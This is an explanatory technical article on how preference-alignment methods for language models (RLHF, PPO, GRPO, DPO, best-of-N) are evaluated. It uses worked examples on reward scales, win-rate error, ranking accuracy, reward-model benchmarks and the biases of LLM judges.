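# Evaluating preference-alignment methods for language models: measures of convergence, run-to-run stability and alignment quality

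## What preference fine-tuning does and what there is to measure

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training that uses judgements of which response to a prompt is better. Developers first train a network on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Later stages teach it to answer, and preference fine-tuning shifts its answers towards the kind that people, or software standing in for people, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method, followed in 2023. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it developed in its work on mathematics.

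Many variants have appeared since. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) recalls a series of papers with "incredible benchmarks but no meaningful adoption". To judge a new method, a reader needs to know how good its models are, how much training they took, and whether a second run would have produced the same result.

### One preference pair, from label to reward

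Suppose the prompt is "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" One response is "three or four days, if you chill it quickly", and the other is "up to two weeks". A labeller picks the first. The prompt and its two responses, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, form a preference pair. Labellers often rank more than two responses at once. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the OpenAI pipeline, in which labellers typically ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

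Before it trains on preference pairs, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning. It trains on prompts with good answers, and each update raises the probability of the tokens in those answers. Lambert reports that InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, followed by about a million preference pairs. At the end of supervised fine-tuning, engineers freeze a copy of the model, called the reference model, and measure all later drift from it.

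Labellers disagree with one another, so a single choice is weak evidence. The Bradley–Terry model treats it as such. It gives each response a score $r$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

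A reward model supplies the scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and its training loss on each pair is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$. Suppose an untrained reward model gives the good rice answer 0.5 and the bad one 0.7. The gap is −0.2, the probability of the labeller's choice is 0.45, and the loss is 0.80. After training, the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the probability is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37.

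This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, so an average reward of 1.2 under one reward model cannot be compared with an average of 1.2 under another. The scores are also estimated from noisy labels, so researchers call the reward used in training a proxy reward and compare it with a gold reward, which they treat as the true standard.

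### The objective the methods share

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next move is to train the language model towards whatever scores highest. Taken alone that goes wrong, because a proxy reward is least trustworthy on text unlike its training data, and hard optimisation leads there. RLHF subtracts a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

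The model in training is $\pi$ and the reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows without limit as $\pi$ moves towards text that the reference model would almost never produce. The coefficient $\lambda$, which many papers write as $\beta$, sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

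The trade-off is visible in a toy case where the model can give only the two rice answers, the reference model gives the good one 30 per cent of the time, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Share of good answers | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (reference model) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 68% | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

The objective is highest when the model gives the good answer 68 per cent of the time. A model that always gave the good answer would earn the most reward but score below the untouched reference model on the full objective. This seems wrong for a question about food safety, but the objective includes only the reward and a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for departing from the reference model. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.1 moves the optimum to 99.9 per cent.

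The 68 per cent comes from an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, state in this form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal model reweights the reference model's own responses, favouring those with high reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Solving for the optimal model at every $\lambda$ would trace the reward–KL frontier, the highest average reward attainable at each KL divergence. For a real model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute, so practical methods approach the optimum in other ways.

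### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-N

In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the current model writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. A value model supplies the expectation by predicting, at each token, the reward still to come, and the difference between the outcome and this prediction is called the advantage. PPO reuses each batch for several updates and clips them to prevent overshooting. With a tolerance of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is more than 1.2 times as probable as it was when sampled. Implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward token by token. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once: the model being trained and the reference, reward and value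 models.

GRPO drops the value model. For each prompt, the current model generates a group of responses, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with rewards of 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so their advantages are 1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. Clipping works as in PPO, but the KL penalty normally enters the loss as a separate term. Lambert points out that when nearly all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives the few exceptions very large advantages. Developers often use GRPO on tasks where a program can check the response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the key. Much of the published evidence on speed and on variation between runs comes from this kind of training, which uses no preference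 pairs.

DPO does without both the separate reward model and the sampling. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \lambda\log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)) + \lambda\log Z(x)$. The awkward $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself, averaged over the dataset $D$ of preference pairs:

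$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This holds in the toy case. At the optimum, the good answer's probability has risen from 30 to 68 per cent, a log-ratio of 0.82, and the bad answer's has fallen from 70 to 32 per cent, a log-ratio of −0.78. The difference of 1.6, times a $\lambda$ of 0.5, gives 0.8, which is the gap between the two reward scores. At the start of training $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Updates then widen the gap between the log-ratios, with most weight on pairs where it still has the wrong sign. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable. Lambert reports that in practice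 both probabilities often drop, with the rejected response's dropping further.

Best-of-N sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged. The starting model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A larger N increases both the reward and the drift from what the model would answer in a single attempt, so N controls the trade-off between them, as $\lambda$ does in other methods. Every answer requires N generations, or sixteen when N is 16. Researchers keep the method in their comparisons because it is simple and, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues note, a strong baseline.

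PPO and GRPO generate new responses throughout training, while standard DPO learns from a fixed dataset, whose responses may come from other models. For Olmo 3, another open model from the Allen Institute, the chosen responses came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Song (2026) explains in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that using fixed data takes little computation but trains the model on text it would seldom write itself. Fresh responses remove that mismatch, but they require much more computation, and poor ones can destabilise training. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to new responses from the current model, so readers cannot tell from the label "DPO" in a table of results where the data came from.

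### The vocabulary of a training run

In each step, the optimiser updates the weights once, using one batch of data. An epoch is a full pass through the dataset, so with 64,000 preference pairs in batches of 128, an epoch takes 500 steps. Both terms are ambiguous for PPO, because each round of generation feeds several updates and "epoch" often means a pass over the newly generated responses. For example, four passes over 512 responses in batches of 128 make 16 updates, which may appear as either 1 step or 16 on a chart labelled "steps".

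A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at some step in training. Every score in a comparison comes from a particular checkpoint that somebody chose. Lambert gives the example of Olmo 3, whose developers chose a checkpoint with higher mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over the ones that did best on chat benchmarks.

The seed is the number that determines a run's random choices. In DPO, it mainly affects the order of the data. In PPO and GRPO, it also affects which responses the model samples, so runs with different seeds train on different responses.

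Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose before training, such as $\lambda$, the batch size and the learning rate, which scales each update. They can determine whether a method appears to work. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reported results similar to or better than those of PPO-based methods with "virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". Yet by Lambert's account, DPO produced no clearly influential model for some months, and the first ones, including Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, all depended on finding a lower learning rate. Such searches can take a lot of computation. For the supervised stage of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the Olmo 3 team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. If one method gets ten attempts at the learning rate and its rival gets one, the difference in their results partly reflects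 the extra tuning.

### Quality, speed and stability

Lambert reads the later comparisons as showing that DPO is "a hair behind" the reinforcement-learning methods, and that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. When the gaps are that small, the conclusion can depend on how someone measured them.

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher compares two methods, A and B, using the same reference model and data. The researcher runs each method with five random seeds and records each trained model's win rate, which here means the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to the reference model's.

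| | Mean at 500 steps | Mean at 1,000 steps | Mean at 2,000 steps | The five runs at 2,000 steps | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | 57 | 64 | 58, 61, 65, 66, 70 | 4.6 |
| B | 58 | 61.5 | 62 | 61, 62, 62, 62, 63 | 0.7 |

A ends with higher alignment quality, by two points on average. B converges faster, coming within a point of its final level after 1,000 steps, while A needs the full 2,000 and may still be climbing. B is also more stable from run to run, since its five runs span two points and A's span twelve.

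Whether A or B is better depends on the training budget and the target score. B leads by 4.5 points at 1,000 steps, but A leads by two at 2,000. A target of 60 favours B, which passes it before step 1,000, but B never reaches 64. The comparison also depends on whether the budget is measured in steps or time. If B generates fresh responses and each of its steps takes three times as long as one of A's, then 1,000 steps of B take as long as 3,000 of A, and B is the slower method in wall-clock time.

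The number of runs matters as much. Someone who trains each method once and compares the scores at 2,000 steps gets one of 25 possible pairings from the table. A scores higher in 15 of them, B in nine, and one is a tie, so a single-run comparison favors B, contrary to the averages, more than a third of the time. A developer who can do only one run and needs a win rate of at least 60 should prefer B, because one of A's five runs falls below 60. A laboratory that trains five models and releases the best would choose A, whose best run scores 70 against 63 for B's. Part of that 70 may be luck in the scoring, however, and Lambert warns against mistaking such luck for a better model.

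All of these verdicts are based on the assumption that a higher win rate means better answers. If the judge favours long answers and A's answers are longer, A's two-point lead may be due entirely to length.

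## Scores for alignment quality: reward, win rate and ranking accuracy

Researchers estimate alignment quality in two ways. They can have the trained model answer new prompts and score its responses, which gives a mean reward, a win rate, a rating or a share of correct answers. Or they can compute the probability the model assigns to each response in existing preference pairs, which gives implicit reward accuracy and ranking accuracy. The second method takes little work because it requires no new responses or judging, but the model might never write the responses in those pairs.

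### Mean reward on held-out prompts

Held-out prompts are prompts that played no part in training. The model $\pi$ writes a response $y_i$ to each of $n$ such prompts $x_i$, and a reward model scores them:

$$\bar r(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x_i)$$

Only differences between rewards are meaningful, so reward is best reported as the gain over the reference model on the same prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point difference in reward is a one-point difference in the log-odds of being preferred. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) notes that mean reward therefore amounts to a win rate on a log-odds scale.

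That scale gives large gaps a lot of weight. Suppose a new model gains 4 points over the reference model on one prompt in ten and loses 0.3 on each of the rest. Its mean reward rises by 0.13. But its predicted chance of beating the reference model is 98 per cent where it gains and 43 per cent elsewhere, an average of 48 per cent, so it loses slightly more often than it wins. The median is less sensitive to a few large gaps. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports the median gain per prompt alongside the win rate.

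Gains under two reward models are comparable only on a common scale, so *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) normalises all its reward models first. If the reward model used for scoring was also used in training, a high mean reward shows that the optimiser worked, but a separate gold reward is needed to assess whether the answers improved. Even a gold reward is a rough standard. UltraRM, the larger reward model that Chittepu and colleagues used for this purpose, agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 69 per cent of 512 prompts.

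### Win rate, ties and the opponent

For a win rate, two models answer the same prompts and a judge picks the better response each time. With half a point for a tie,

$$W = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{n}$$

Suppose a model wins on 90 of 200 prompts, loses on 70 and ties on 40. Its win rate is 55 per cent if each tie counts as half a win, 56 per cent if ties are discarded, and 45 per cent if ties count as losses. A win rate of 45 per cent reported without the tie rule could therefore come from a model that wins more often than it loses. An advantage of counting each tie as half a win is that the two models' win rates add up to 100 per cent.

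Zhang and Ranganath argue that preference data alone can justify only a win rate or an average of some increasing function of the preference probability. They prove that only these scores meet two requirements. First, when there is one prompt and each model has one fixed response, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. Second, each prompt and response must count in proportion to how often it occurs. The proof doesn't determine which function to average, and the example above shows that averaging log-odds can rank models differently from averaging plain probabilities. It also takes the judge's preferences as given, even though judges have biases.

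A win rate compares two models, so it depends on the opponent. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the best method beat ordinary DPO on 62.4 per cent of prompts, with UltraRM as judge. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own, the same method scored 13.7 per cent and ordinary DPO scored 11.4 per cent. Against such a strong opponent, a 2.3-point lead is larger than it looks, and in log-odds it corresponds to a head-to-head win rate of about 55 per cent. The different judge and prompts may explain why this is lower than 62.4 per cent.

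### The sampling error of a win rate

Suppose the judge would prefer the model's response on a share $p$ of all the prompts that users might send, and a researcher draws $n$ of them at random. Each prompt scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A single score has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. The variances of independent scores add, so the total over $n$ prompts has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

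$$\mathrm{SE}(W) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95 per cent of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. For a measured win rate of 55 per cent, the formula gives:

| Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 48.1 to 61.9 |
| 800 | 1.8 points | 51.6 to 58.4 |

The result is compatible with the two models being equally good if it comes from 200 prompts, but favours the first model if it comes from 800. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the margin of error, so an interval of ±1 percentage point would take about 9,500 prompts.

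Counting ties as half a point slightly reduces the standard error, because those scores lie close to the average. If $w$ is the share of wins and $t$ the share of ties, the variance of one score is $w + t/4 - W^2$. For the 90 wins, 70 losses and 40 ties above, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points.

The formula assumes independent comparisons. Sixteen responses to each of 50 prompts make 800 comparisons, but responses to the same prompt tend to win or lose together, so the true error is larger than the formula's 1.8 points. The formula also treats the model as fixed, so it covers evaluation noise but not the variation from retraining with another seed.

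### What a common opponent can hide

Comparing ten methods with one another takes 45 head-to-head contests, while comparing each of them with one fixed opponent takes ten. Most published tables use a fixed opponent and leave the reader to infer which of two methods is better. That inference can fail badly. Here a judge ranks the responses of methods A and B and opponent O on 100 prompts:

| Prompts | Judge's order, best first | A against O | B against O | A against B |
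|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | B, A, O | win | win | loss |
| 20 | A, O, B | win | loss | win |
| 40 | O, B, A | loss | loss | loss |
| **Win rate** | | **60%** | **40%** | **20%** |

A's win rate against O is 20 points higher than B's, yet B gives a better answer than A on 80 of the 100 prompts. The judge is consistent on every prompt, but each comparison with O shows only whether a response is better than O's. On those 80 prompts, A and B either both beat O or both lose to it, so their win rates against O don't reflect B's lead over A.

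This could not happen if each model had a single Bradley–Terry strength, because odds would then multiply along a chain. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, if A is preferred to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, then A must be preferred to C with probability 0.778. In the table, A has odds of 1.5 against O, and O has odds of 1.5 against B. Multiplying these gives odds of 2.25, or a predicted win rate of 69 per cent for A against B, but the actual win rate is 20 per cent. Ranking methods by their results against a common opponent relies on this assumption, and a direct comparison between the two leading methods tests it.

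### Ratings and checkable answers

A judge can also rate each response separately on a fixed scale, such as MT-Bench's scale from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the mean rating. This doesn't require a second response for comparison, but the scores of good models cluster near the top of the scale. If the ratings on 80 prompts have a standard deviation of 2, the mean has a standard error of 0.22, so a gap of 0.3 between two models may be noise.

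Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, report ratings and win rates for the same models. They used various reward models to label preference pairs, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set with DPO. Three of their results show these scores diverging. The length-controlled win rate is the AlpacaEval 2 win rate adjusted for answer length.

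| Reward model that labelled the pairs | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 32.1% | 26.1% | 7.34 | 1,968 |
| FsfairX | 49.7% | 37.8% | 7.64 | 2,368 |
| GRM with a penalty on length | 40.2% | 44.5% | 7.29 | 1,571 |

The FsfairX labels gave the best model by plain win rate and by rating, but the penalised GRM labels gave the best model by length-controlled win rate, so reporting only one of these metrics could support either choice. On MT-Bench, the model trained with the penalised GRM labels scored slightly below the model without DPO.

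Checkable tasks need no judge, because a program compares the answer with a key or runs the code against tests. The score is the share of tasks the model gets right, and its standard error is calculated the same way as a win rate's. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks, many of them checkable, and found better performance in mathematics but little gain on complex reasoning. These scores measure only what the key or tests cover. A correct sum gets full credit even if the explanation is rude or muddled, and much of what preference data teaches cannot be checked against a key.

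### Two kinds of accuracy on preference pairs

Implicit reward accuracy uses the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, which researchers call the implicit reward margin. (Some papers also multiply it by $\lambda$.) A pair counts as correct if the margin is positive:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} > 0$$

Ranking accuracy drops the reference model and counts a pair as correct if $\log\pi(y_c\mid x) > \log\pi(y_r\mid x)$. Both scores are the share of correct pairs. They can give opposite verdicts on the same pair:

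| Log-probability | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −60 | −50 | −10 |
| After training | −58 | −55 | −3 |
| Change | +2 | −5 | **+7** |

The margin is +7, so the pair is correct by implicit reward. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, its DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.40. Yet the model still ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. It was about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response before training, and is about 20 times as likely ($e^3$) after it.

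Implicit reward accuracy measures what training changed, while ranking accuracy also reflects where the reference model started. Length affects ranking accuracy too, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and longer responses usually get lower values. For example, if the reference model gives a 40-token chosen response a log-probability of −60 and a 25-token rejected response −50, the rejected response ranks higher. The averages per token are −1.5 and −2, so the length-normalised ranking is correct even before training.

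### Low ranking accuracy in trained models

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) drew attention to the gap between the two measures in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They preferred ranking accuracy for studying training because users receive samples from $\pi$, not from the ratio of $\pi$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but they did not recommend it as a measure of quality. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, ranked fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly on common preference datasets.

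Some of that shortfall is built into the objective. If a share $\alpha$ of labellers prefers the chosen response, the exact optimum satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

For the pair above, the reference gap is −10 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If 80 per cent of labellers prefer the chosen response, the last term is 13.9 and the optimum ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 3.9. If only 70 per cent do, the term is 8.5, and even a perfectly trained model would favour the rejected response by 1.5. The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the optimum ranks correctly.

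On the AlpacaFarm validation set, four well-known models ranked 40 to 42 per cent of pairs correctly, or 53 to 54 per cent after length normalisation. Their idealised accuracies, taken as medians over a range of $\lambda$, were mostly above 90 per cent. Chen and colleagues report a gap of 19 to 59 percentage points. The penalty for drift therefore explains little of the gap, which arises mostly because real training falls short of the optimum.

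They attribute this to the difficulty of reversing a wrong initial ranking. If the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$ in log-probability, the ranking becomes correct only once the pair's loss falls to $-\log\sigma(\lambda c)$. This threshold is 0.31 for the pair above, where $c$ is 10, and about 0.00005 for two long responses with a gap of 100. DPO's updates on a pair shrink as its loss falls. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the initially wrong pairs by the time validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the progress came from widening margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

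They also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, using a GPT-4 judge on 500 responses. The two scores rose together while the weights stayed close to the reference model. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. They saw this pattern both during a single epoch of DPO and across a set of models they trained with different strengths of the reference model's influence. The single-epoch evidence is weak because win rates ranged only from about 63 to 66 per cent, and the standard error on 500 prompts is 2.1 points. Win rates across the set of models spanned more than 20 points, so noise is a much less likely explanation there.

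### What later work has added

Zhang and Ranganath, who also worked on the 2024 study, offered an explanation for the divergence. A score on fixed pairs does not measure how often the model writes those responses. At a log-probability of −58, the chosen response above would appear less than once in $10^{25}$ samples. Training can improve its rank while making bad responses outside the pairs more likely, so the loss and both accuracies improve while the win rate falls. They recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

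Implicit reward accuracy has turned out to be no safer. Chittepu and colleagues trained several DPO variants with six seeds each. Two of them differ only in how they sample the training comparisons:

| Method | Implicit reward accuracy | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| DPO-PoP-random | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| DPO-PoP-iter | 80.0% | 57.8% |

The random variant ranks responses no more accurately than ordinary DPO, but its own responses clearly beat DPO's. The iterative variant is nine points more accurate but wins less often. Chittepu and colleagues trace its extra accuracy to pairs of responses that are nearly equal in quality. It ranks more of these pairs correctly, but fewer of the pairs with a clear difference. When they replaced the extra labels that both variants depend on with uninformative ones, the iterative variant's accuracy rose slightly while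 its win rate fell, which makes accuracy a poor guide to which model to release.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, examine when DPO leaves rankings wrong. They define an "undesirable solution space" of models that have improved on the reference model but still favour the rejected response, as with the pair at −58 and −55. They argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF for alignment only if the optimal model prefers the chosen response in every pair. Their remedy, which adds a margin to the loss, had a win rate of 32.6 per cent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, against 28.9 for DPO. Whether the undesirable region is a flaw is debatable because, as they acknowledge, the RLHF optimum can also favour the rejected response when the penalty for drift outweighs a weak preference. The higher win rate also does not by itself show that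 more pairs are ranked correctly.

The mix of comparisons in the data also matters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) uses a toy model with three possible responses and one adjustable parameter, so raising one response necessarily lowers another. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO increased the average reward. With 50 comparisons of one pair and five of each of the others, DPO reversed part of the true order and ended with a lower average reward than the untrained model. Real language models have far more adjustable parameters, so the example shows only that this failure is possible.

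### Reward-model benchmarks as predictors

Training a language model against a reward model is expensive, so developers want to know beforehand whether the reward model is good. The usual test is its accuracy, the share of benchmark pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses "proxy gap" for the discrepancy between that accuracy and the quality of the trained language model.

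How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts results depends on how developers use the model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing earns 25 per cent. When 113 reward models chose among 16 responses per prompt in best-of-N sampling, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the tasks. In PPO training with 17 reward models, the benchmark was useful mainly for spotting the bad ones. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, about as good as one trained with DPO. Some high scorers did much worse, chiefly those built from a different model lineage than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model in their own setting rather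 than download the model itself.

Razin and colleagues explain why accuracy is enough for best-of-N but not for PPO. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. PPO and similar methods also use the size of the gaps between scores. If one reward model gives a prompt's typical responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, both have the same accuracy, but the gaps that drive the updates are 30 times smaller under the first. Razin and colleagues call the spread of rewards over a model's own responses the reward variance, and prove that when it is low, any reward, including the gold reward, rises slowly.

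They tested this on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a policy-gradient method called RLOO. One reward model was perfectly accurate because it kept the gold reward's order, but it shrank the differences between scores. Training with it raised the gold reward more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the model's own responses correctly. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in gold reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.51 for accuracy on standard pairs. The negative sign is partly due to the specially built reward model, as they point out, and the comparison covers only a few reward models. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Reward variance also depends on the language model being trained, and in a further experiment the best reward model changed with the starting model, so a single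 leaderboard cannot show which reward model is best for every starting model.

Several groups have proposed better predictors than pairwise accuracy:

- *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out a rationale before their verdict. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, accuracy of the verdict had a correlation of 0.37 with results after RLHF, and a score that also checks the rationale had 0.95. The verdict accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 per cent, and so narrow a range depresses any correlation.
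- *Reward Auditor* (2025) measures how unreliable a reward model becomes when its inputs are perturbed. This risk had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the win rate of the trained models, also under perturbation.
- Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, test whether a reward model's internal representation separates good from bad on six dimensions, such as harmlessness and correctness. They find a strong correlation with results after PPO.

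Each predictor's developers measured its correlation on reward models and tasks they chose, so these correlations do not show which predictor would perform best if all were tested on the same models and tasks.

Shinoda and colleagues report that reward models' average accuracy on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, was "not correlated" with the alignment scores of the models they trained. Their largest reward model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 96.6 per cent on RewardBench, while the 7-billion-parameter FsfairX scored 86.7 per cent. Llama models trained on labels from these two reward models nevertheless had AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 49.6 and 49.7 per cent. For Gemma-2-9b, labels from the larger reward model led to a higher win rate, 61.5 per cent compared with 58.6 per cent.

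Shinoda and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, but one can be calculated from their tables. Across the nine reward models and variants, average benchmark accuracy correlates with win rate at about 0.15 for Llama and 0.32 for Gemma. Nine data points are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent interval around 0.15 runs from −0.57 to 0.74, and the nine come from only three reward models, two of them with several corrections for bias. The study is good evidence that ten more points of benchmark accuracy can bring no improvement in quality, but weak evidence that accuracy and quality are unrelated in general.

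## Errors and biases of the judges behind win rates

Win rates for alignment methods usually come from an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a person, mainly because it costs less. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Each pair took about 12 minutes to judge at 25 dollars an hour, or roughly 5 dollars. The annotators judged five criteria and wrote a reason for each, so a simple choice would cost less. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) puts the price of an LLM verdict at 0.1 to 1.5 cents. At these rates, judging responses to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 would cost about 4,000 dollars with human annotators and 1 to 12 dollars with an LLM, which a laboratory can afford for every checkpoint. Other researchers can also rerun the same LLM judge on the same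 responses, which is hard to do with a team of annotators.

How well these judges agree with people depends on the task. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human labels, Soumik's five judges matched the label 58 to 66 per cent of the time with a plain prompt, and the best combination of judge and prompt reached 71 per cent. Ties were allowed, so chance agreement was only about 36 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement, and the best combination scored 0.55. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports kappas of 0.62 to 0.71 for five judges. On PRIMEAPE, the five best judges averaged only 0.28, partly because annotators often chose a tie and the judges seldom did.

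Human labels contain mistakes too. If a judge is right 80 per cent of the time, a label is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the judge agrees with the label on 74 per cent of pairs, which understates the judge's accuracy. PRIMEAPE has only one annotator per pair, so its labels can't be used to estimate how often two people would have agreed.

### Random error pulls win rates towards 50 per cent

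Judges' errors and biases distort a win rate differently. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors, which come from gaps in a judge's knowledge or reasoning, from biases, which are systematic reactions to features unrelated to quality.

Take a judge that picks the better response with probability $a$, whichever model wrote it, and a model whose true win rate is $w$. The judge records a win for the model in two situations. Either the model's response is better and the judge is right, which happens with probability $aw$, or the response is worse and the judge is wrong, which happens with probability $(1-a)(1-w)$. The expected win rate is therefore

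$$p = aw + (1-a)(1-w), \qquad\text{or}\qquad p - \tfrac12 = (2a-1)\left(w - \tfrac12\right)$$

The second form shows that the judge's errors multiply the win rate's distance from 50 per cent by $2a-1$. The factor is 0.4 for a judge with 70 per cent accuracy, about the same as the judge in a benchmark of 17 alignment algorithms. Suppose the model truly wins on 140 of 200 prompts, or 70 per cent. The judge recognises 98 of those wins and mistakes 18 of the 60 losses for wins, so the measured win rate is 116 out of 200, or 58 per cent.

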